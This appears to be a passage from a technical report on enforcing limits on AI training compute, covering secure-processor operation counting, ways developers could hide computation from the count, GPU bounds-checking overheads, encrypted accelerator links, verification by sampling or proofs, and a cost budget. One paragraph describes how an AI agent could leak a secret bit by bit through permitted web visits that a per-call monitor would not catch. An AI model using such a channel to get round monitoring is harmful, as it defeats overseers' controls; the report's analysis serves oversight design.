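A limit on the total computation behind a model is a useful test case because laws already use such totals as a rough measure of a model's capabilities, and because the rule depends on every accelerator that contributed. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to enforce it without collecting one enormous log. They assume that a secure processor, which they call the Interlock, controls all data entering and leaving each accelerator. It also counts the accelerator's own operations, for example from the chip's performance counters, by scanning the GPU kernels, or by estimating from power use. The counting works as follows:

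1. The accelerator switches off long enough to lose any stored data, then starts again.
2. Its Interlock creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the Interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have influenced the data and the number of operations each performed.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions it already lists, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

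The sum of the counts in an accelerator's log is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data on that accelerator. Petrie and Aarne use a small example to show why the log needs a separate count for each session. Accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | A's log | B's log | With one running total |
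|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | A has 2,000 |
| A sends to B, and B performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| B sends back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A adds 3,000 to its 2,000 and has 5,000 |

The true total is 3,000. With one running total, A counts its own 2,000 operations twice, because a single total doesn't record that B's 3,000 already includes them. In training, where accelerators exchange results at every step, this error would grow very quickly. If two accelerators each perform 1,000 operations per step and then add each other's totals, after ten steps each would have a total of 2,046,000, while the true figure is 20,000.

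Keeping the larger total instead of adding would also fail, because it can undercount. If A and C each perform 2,000 operations independently and both send their results to B, the larger total is 2,000, but the correct total is 4,000.

The log stays small, at about 28 bytes per entry, or roughly 30 megabytes for a million sessions. Petrie and Aarne compare this with the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange, though attaching the log to many short messages would add a lot of overhead.

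During a large transfer, the accelerator may still be computing the end of a message while the Interlock sends the beginning. Operations performed in the meantime could influence the later part without appearing in the attached log. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance to the count in advance and halting the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. The Interlock also holds back incoming data until the transfer ends. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up, because receivers keep the highest count for each session instead of adding the counts together.

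The protocol can also undercount computation. Petrie and Aarne mention work on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning for training. If a developer generated 100 examples and kept the best one, the log might include only part of the computation used for all 100.

### Why outside data need an explanation or a delay

A developer could try to get around the limit by hiding earlier work in the data that a job loads. If the limit is 10^26 operations, the developer could train a model up to the limit, save the weights, restart the accelerators to reset their counts to zero, and load the weights again labeled as "training data". Each round adds another 10^26 operations of training, but the logged count never exceeds the limit.

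Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. In the first, the Interlock records the hash and size of all data from outside, and the developer must later show that an auditor inspected data with the same hash, for example to confirm that people wrote it. In the second, the Interlock accepts data only if its hash was recorded long enough ago, either by an auditor or on a public blockchain, a shared record that is hard to change afterwards.

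With a delay of three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 operations in rounds of 10^26 would need ten rounds and nine delays, or 27 months of waiting. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and 30 months. A developer could also split one training run into several smaller ones that secretly exchange results while they run. A delay of a few seconds might make this impractical, because accelerators that train a model together exchange results at every step. If a step took one second and each exchange were delayed by five, the run would take six times as long.

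Both defences have gaps. A delay doesn't reveal how much computation went into old data. If a developer downloads a model published a year ago, the weights pass the test, but the operations that produced them never enter the log. An auditor who accepts only human writing would have to reject AI-generated text, which is commonly used in training. Petrie and colleagues consider computation smuggled in as training data an open problem, though they expect that it can be solved. Small amounts of data could enter without explanation, but the Interlock would have to keep a running total. If the allowance were one gigabyte a day, a developer could bring in the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-parameter model in 16 days.

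Load-time checks could make the counting simpler. If each GPU kernel came with a proof of its operation count, such as 2*abc* for a matrix multiplication, the Interlock could add that number to its total at each launch. It would no longer have to estimate the count from power use or trust the chip's counters. The rest of the protocol would still have to run throughout the job.

### Three borderline cases

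Whether a rule needs a monitor often depends on how the developer writes the program. In the next two examples, the job's starting weights are random, each training step takes 10^20 operations, and the limit is 10^26 operations.

If the length of a training loop is fixed before the loop starts, its operation count doesn't have to be watched during the run. A job that trains for exactly 500,000 steps uses 5 × 10^25 operations, half the limit. A certificate can prove this with the invariant that after *k* steps the job has used *k* × 10^20 operations. If the host chooses the number of steps when the job starts, the certificate needs the precondition that the number is at most a million, which the loader tests once.

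Developers sometimes train a model until its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, stops falling. Nobody can prove in advance when that will happen, because it depends on the data, and it might never happen. But if the program always stops by step 800,000, a certificate can prove that it uses at most 8 × 10^25 operations. The exact total remains unknown until the run ends, but the safety rule only sets a maximum.

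If the developer raises the cap to two million steps, the proof fails, even if the loss would have stopped the job after 300,000. The developer can add a counter that stops the job after a million steps, and the certificate then only has to prove that the counter works. This check runs inside the program and adds one addition and one comparison per step.

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as a web search or a program that sends email. The model's output determines which tool comes next, and nobody can predict that from the code. Many rules about the agent don't depend on this prediction. For example, the GPU kernels that run the model stay inside their buffers whatever text they produce. An ordinary program on the host reads the model's output and calls the tools, and a proof can establish that this program calls only tools on an approved list, makes at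 most 100 calls, and never sends email after reading a private file. The proof covers every possible output of the model, including one that a malicious user has manipulated. The host program still has to test each call during the run, but this adds little overhead because there is only one set of tests per tool call.

Other rules about the agent are harder to enforce. If a tool lets the agent write and launch a new GPU kernel, that kernel needs its own load-time check. The list of tools also doesn't prevent leaks through permitted actions. Suppose the agent has read a secret and may then visit either of two approved web pages. Each visit could reveal one bit to whoever runs the pages, so ten visits could distinguish between 1,024 possible secrets. A monitor that checks each call would find nothing wrong, because every visit obeys the list. To prevent the leak, the host program would have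 to cut off web access once the agent had read the secret, which would also stop an honest agent from finishing its search.

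## What continuous monitoring costs in throughput

The overhead of a runtime monitor depends on how often it runs and whether the program has to wait for it. An AI agent may call a tool every few seconds, so checking each call adds almost no overhead. A GPU reads and writes memory billions of times a second, and checking every access can slow a program by a third.

### Testing every memory access

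A compiler can protect the filling kernel without a proof by adding a test before each write. The test looks up where the buffer starts and ends, and reports an error if the address lies outside it. *cuCatch* (2023) describes a debugging tool that does this in software on NVIDIA GPUs and slows programs by 19% on average.

In *GPUArmor*, Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2026) report that cuCatch slowed a newer set of programs, including scientific, telecoms and graphics software, by nearly 36%. They then simulated a GPU with two extra instructions, one that fetches a buffer's limits and one that tests an address against them, and a small on-chip memory that holds recently fetched limits. With this hardware, the average slowdown fell to 8%.

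GPUs handle such tests fairly well. Accesses to the GPU's main memory made up only about 6% of the instructions in these programs, and a GPU can run other threads while one waits. Some programs had more than 1,000 buffers but used only a few at a time, so a small memory for limits was enough. In an earlier version of the work, Ibn Ziad and colleagues (2025) found that without this memory, searching a plain list of buffers for limits slowed programs by a factor of about 2 on average and up to 22.

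That version also gave a much lower overhead for the full design, 2.3%, but it was measured against programs that already contained the added instructions. Even though they did nothing there, those instructions added up to 5% to the running time, so the 8% figure is safer to use.

Ibn Ziad and colleagues also simulated a variant that works on existing programs without recompiling them, with an overhead of 2.2%. It stores a tag in the unused bits of each address and compares it with the buffer's tag. Because there are 126 usable tags, the check catches about 99.2% of stray addresses. That is good enough for finding bugs, but an attacker who could keep trying would succeed after about 126 attempts on average. With a valid certificate, the attacker has no such chance.

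*CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) replaces ordinary addresses with capabilities, which combine an address with its limits and permissions in a form that programs cannot forge. The hardware tests every access against these limits. On a prototype GPU core, this slowed programs by 1.6% on average. The main drawback is the extra chip area. A simple design needs 103% more storage for the threads' registers, but neighbouring threads usually have the same limits, and storing those once cuts the increase to 14%. Naylor and colleagues also rewrote the same programs in Rust, which adds bounds tests in software, and those tests slowed the programs by 34%.

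None of the hardware designs is available in a GPU that a company can buy for training. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool for ordinary NVIDIA GPUs that stores each buffer's limits next to its data. The tool slowed 44 programs, including two Llama language models, by 13% on average and used 0.3% more memory.

| Scheme | Where the test happens | Average slowdown | Where it ran |
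|---|---|---|---|
| cuCatch | Software | 19%, or 36% in the later comparison | NVIDIA GPUs |
| CuSafe | Software | 13% | NVIDIA GPUs |
| Rust bounds tests | Software | 34% | Prototype GPU core |
| GPUArmor | Hardware, with compiler support | 8% | Simulation |
| GPUArmor without recompiling | Hardware | 2.2% | Simulation |
| CHERI-SIMT | Hardware | 1.6% | Prototype GPU core |

On the GPUs that companies own today, testing every access would therefore add 13% or more overhead, well above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne allow for a regulated safety measure. At 13%, a 90-day training run would take nearly 12 days longer. Huang and colleagues measured a similar range of overhead, 2% to 21%, while their tests were active.

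### Checking on separate hardware

A monitor can also run beside the program instead of inside it. Computer architects have tried this mainly on ordinary processors.

*The Guardian Council* (Ainsworth and Jones, 2020) simulates a large processor core with up to 24 tiny cores attached. A hardware channel copies selected instructions, such as loads and stores, into queues, and the tiny cores check them. The main core waits only if a queue fills up. When the tiny cores tested every memory access, it took all 24 to cut the average slowdown to 4.9%. For the simpler check that indirect jumps land only at approved places, four cores were enough to make the slowdown negligible. The 24 cores would add at most 2.8% to the processor's power use and 8.4% to its area.

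Ainsworth and Jones also ran two monitors at once. The slowdown was roughly that of the slower monitor alone, because when one monitor delays the program, the other has less to check in the same time. Adding up the slowdowns from several such monitors would therefore overstate the total.

*HerQules* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) needs less new hardware. The program reports its actions to a verifier in a separate process through an append-only queue, so if an attacker takes over the program, the reports already sent remain as evidence. The operating system holds each request from the program until the verifier has caught up, so a program that has broken the rule cannot affect anything outside itself. Enforcing a rule about jumps slowed programs by 14.4% on average in the fastest version. *HerQules* excludes secrecy rules because data could leak before the verifier reacts.

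A monitor can add few processor cycles and still slow programs a lot. *DExIE* (Spang, Lavan and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for the small processors in connected devices. It made the processor wait for at most 10.4% more cycles, but in most cases programs took 1.5 to 1.75 times as long, because some processors had to run at a lower clock speed with the monitor attached. The most suitable processors had no slowdown.

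These results are only a rough guide for GPUs. NVIDIA's GA100 has 128 processing units, each holding up to 2,048 threads, so checking every access on separate cores would take far more than 24 cores. The monitor could still lag behind on a GPU, with Petrie and Aarne's Interlock holding outgoing data until the monitor had checked everything that might have influenced that data.

### Proving that the tests are there

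A loader can combine runtime tests with a load-time check. The producer inserts the tests, and the certificate proves that they are present and that the program cannot bypass them, so the loader doesn't have to trust the tool that inserted them.

*Guardian* (2024) comes close to this on GPUs, but without the proof. It gives each application one region of GPU memory and adds a test before every load, store and indirect jump. Only a trusted manager can reach the GPU, and it launches only GPU kernels that contain the tests, so the tool that adds the tests must also be trusted. Guardian doesn't protect an application's buffers from each other, because keeping limits for every buffer would take too much memory and time.

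Software fault isolation, the method that Necula and Lee compared with their packet filters, often avoids tests by changing the address instead. Suppose an application's region is 2^30 bytes long, about a gigabyte, and starts at a multiple of 2^30. Taking the lowest 30 bits of any address and adding the region's start always gives an address inside the region. In the filling kernel, the thread would do this:

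1. *a* := *out* + 4*i*
2. *a* := *start* + (*a* mod 2^30)
3. store *v* at address *a*

An address already inside the region stays the same. The *i* + 1 version might still overwrite another of the application's buffers, but it could not access anyone else's memory.

An attacker could try to bypass line 2 by jumping straight to line 3 with a different value in *a*, or by changing *a* between lines 2 and 3. The loader's verification condition rules out both because it requires *a* to be a permitted address on every path to line 3. If a path skips line 2, nothing establishes that *a* is permitted, so the proof fails.

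For a fixed pattern like this one, the loader may not need a certificate. A validator for software fault isolation can read the machine code once and reject the program if it finds a store without its protective instructions, or a jump into the middle of a group made up of a store and its protective instructions. Browsers do something similar for WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for web pages. They check in one pass that every instruction receives the right types of data and that jumps go only to marked places. The browser's compiler then ensures that each memory access stays inside the program's memory, so the compiler must still be trusted.

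Such a validator takes time proportional to the length of the code. A 100-kilobyte GPU kernel contains about 6,400 instructions if each takes 16 bytes. At an assumed 10 nanoseconds per instruction, validating it would take 64 microseconds, and validating 1,000 kernels of that size would take 64 milliseconds.

The load-time check therefore adds almost no overhead, but the inserted instructions still slow the program. CuSafe's 13% roughly indicates the overhead of testing every access on a GPU. A producer can reduce the slowdown by proving as many accesses safe as possible and testing only the rest. Honeycomb already divides the work this way, and Ibn Ziad and colleagues (2025) expect compilers to lower their overhead by removing tests on provably safe accesses. If a proof covered nine in ten accesses, and every test took the same time, the overhead would fall from 13% to 1.3%.

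### Encrypting the links between accelerators

A count of the operations used to produce a model can't be trusted if someone can alter it as it passes between accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work an H100 would need to protect its data with AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and detects changes to it. They allow about 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for detecting changes, and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations an H100 can do each second.

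| Data path | Bytes per second | Operations per second at 75 per byte | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 billion | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory, on the GPU's own package | 3,000 billion | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11.4% |
| PCIe, between the GPU and the host | 128 billion | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |

The printed calculation for PCIe reuses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 billion bytes a second, which would again give 11%. The stated 0.5% follows from 128 billion bytes a second, the H100's total PCIe bandwidth in both directions.

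These percentages describe work, energy or circuit area at full bandwidth. If dedicated circuits do the encryption, the GPU won't necessarily slow down by that much. But the estimate leaves out the delay that encryption adds to each message and command, and measurements suggest this delay matters a great deal.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested eight B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. They ran each workload on the same server with and without confidential computing. This mode encrypts data so that the server's operator cannot read or alter it, and it covers the NVLink and PCIe connections and the commands that start GPU kernels.

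| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with modified software | under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The arithmetic inside the GPU kernels ran at full speed, but launching the kernels accounted for part of the slowdown. Each launch took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, an increase close to the ten microseconds that El-Hadedy's gate added. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence that the host starts with a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%. A loader could use the same method to test the preconditions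 of a whole sequence at once, as long as the sequence's sizes and buffers did not change.

Encrypting the links between GPUs slowed training, and software could not remove the slowdown. Encryption cut the bandwidth of direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18% and raised the time for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. This affects training because GPUs exchange results throughout each step. With 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes less time, so communication makes up a larger share of the step.

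Confidential mode on the older H100 protects less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it encrypts the PCIe connection but neither the GPU's memory nor NVLink, so several H100s have to communicate securely through the host. On a single H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took 21% to 30% longer, depending on the model. Software settings may account for some of the slowdown, since Asad and Grunseid saw similar losses on the B200 before they changed the software.

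The figures for training on eight GPUs may understate the slowdown on a large cluster. In confidential mode, a network card cannot read a GPU's memory directly, so data for another server has to pass through the host at about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU, while the fastest network cards can carry 100 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They expect a newer standard for connecting devices securely to remove the detour, but the hardware and drivers they tested do not yet support it.

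Petrie and Aarne also sketch a method that takes less computation, for an Interlock that cannot encrypt everything. Two Interlocks share a secret random schedule. The sender attaches genuine signatures to the blocks of data on the schedule and fake ones to the rest, and the receiver checks some of the genuine ones. If one block in 100 has a genuine signature and the receiver checks half of those, an attacker who alters one block escapes detection 99.5% of the time, but one who alters 1,000 blocks escapes less than 1% of the time. The computation falls by a factor of about 100, to 0.03% of an H100's capacity. Because the data travel unencrypted, anyone who taps the cable can read them.

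### Logging every operation or keeping a count

At 10 kilobytes a second, Petrie and Aarne's full log would take up 78 gigabytes per accelerator over 90 days, which fits on a small drive. The difficulty comes when each accelerator needs the whole cluster's log to check a rule about the whole job.

The next table compares this with the counter log, which holds 28 bytes for each accelerator. The percentages are shares of the bandwidth of a 100-gigabyte-a-second network card. The last column assumes that accelerators exchange data 500 times a second and attach the whole counter log each time.

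| Accelerators | Full log, per second | Share of the card | Counter log | Share of the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 GB | 0.1% | 0.28 MB | 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 1 GB | 1% | 2.8 MB | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 GB | 10% | 28 MB | 14% |

Under this assumption the small counter log uses slightly more bandwidth than the full one but much less storage. It stays at about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators, while the full log would reach 78 petabytes after 90 days. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate machines could summarise the counts of whole groups, which would shrink the log in large clusters.

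A program also has to report its launches to whatever keeps the count. Chen and colleagues measured 102 nanoseconds for a message sent through an add-in card and estimated that a new processor instruction would take under 2 nanoseconds. At 5,500 launches a second, messages through the card would take up 0.06% of the time.

### Re-computing a sample or proving every step

A log doesn't show that the chip carried out its instructions, so Petrie and Aarne want the secure processor to re-compute a random sample of each result. They would like that processor to match one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the work. At that rate, it would catch an error affecting 1,000 entries of a matrix 99.5% of the time, but one affecting 100 entries only 41% of the time.

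For matrix multiplication, a random vector gives a much stronger test. Suppose the accelerator returns *C* as the product *A* × *B*. The secure processor picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *C* × *r* with *A* × (*B* × *r*). If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For the large Llama 3 multiplication, one round takes about 270 million operations, compared with 480 billion for the multiplication itself. Ten rounds would miss an error less than once in 1,000 tries and use 0.6% as many operations as the multiplication. The secure processor still has to read all three matrices, and it must tolerate the small rounding differences that are normal on a GPU, so very small changes could be hidden among them.

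Both methods require the secure processor to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a particular computation was correct, which the checker can verify quickly without seeing the private inputs or repeating the work. Each run needs a new proof, whereas a certificate covers every run of a program.

Making such proofs is slow. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as much harder to prove than inference because it is long, often random, and builds each step on the last. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) makes the task easier by proving only fine-tuning, in which a small added component changes while the large model stays fixed. Proving one training step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds, or 31.2 seconds with an added component twice as large. Combining the proofs of 10,000 steps took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and a laptop could check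 the final proof in 0.18 seconds.

Proving 10,000 steps one after another, at 16.8 seconds each, would take 47 hours. One training step on 2,048 tokens takes roughly 10^14 operations for a model with 8 billion parameters, or a quarter of a second on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. If proving each step for such a model took 16.8 seconds, proving would take nearly 70 times as long as training. Proving changes to the whole model would take even longer, because restricting the changes to a small component made the problem about ten times smaller.

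Other proofs cover only the result of training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a fixed set of weights reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation this proof requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this approach to large language models. Its proof prevents a developer from swapping in other weights or claiming a score the weights do not reach. But it does not show how many operations the training took, so a developer who had trained far past a legal limit could still produce a valid proof.

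### A budget for one policy

Suppose a policy requires a load-time proof for every GPU kernel, a count of the operations used to train the model, and encrypted links. A training job runs for 90 days on 10,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, or about $65 million. It uses 1,000 GPU kernels, launches kernels 5,500 times a second on each accelerator, and exchanges data 500 times in each one-second training step.

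The low estimate assumes that the developer submits the certificates in advance and that encryption reduces throughput only by the amount Petrie and Aarne calculated for NVLink. The high estimate assumes that the cluster waits three hours for the proof checker and that encryption reduces throughput as much as it did in Asad and Grunseid's slower training test with 16-bit numbers.

| Part of the policy | Low estimate | High estimate |
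|---|---|---|
| Finding 1,000 proofs at $70 each and checking them | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| Testing preconditions, 50 to 400 nanoseconds per launch | 0.03% | 0.22% |
| Reporting launches and sending the counter log | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Encrypting the links | 3.4% | 13% |
| Total | 3.7% | 13.7% |

Neither total meets the 1–2% limit for typical scenarios. The low estimate is within the 5% limit for regulated measures, but the high one would need the kind of high-level support that Petrie and Aarne associate with 20%. The policy would cost between $2.4 million and $8.9 million. The low figure is optimistic because it ignores the delays that slowed the B200s, and the high figure leaves out the cost of confidential traffic between servers.

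Without encryption, the policy would reduce throughput by 0.3% to 0.7%. Counting operations requires messages that nobody can alter, but they don't have to be secret, so signing randomly chosen blocks could replace encryption. Petrie and Aarne suggest always signing the most important blocks, such as those that carry the count. A developer who wanted to mix in results from uncounted accelerators would have to replace a large amount of data, which random checks are good at catching. If a one-gigabyte exchange consisted of 1,000 blocks and a developer replaced all of them, the example schedule would miss it less than 1% of the time. However, without encryption the policy would no longer protect the model's weights from someone tapping the links.

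Replacing the load-time proofs with CuSafe's runtime tests would instead add about 13% overhead, raising even the low estimate to nearly 17%.
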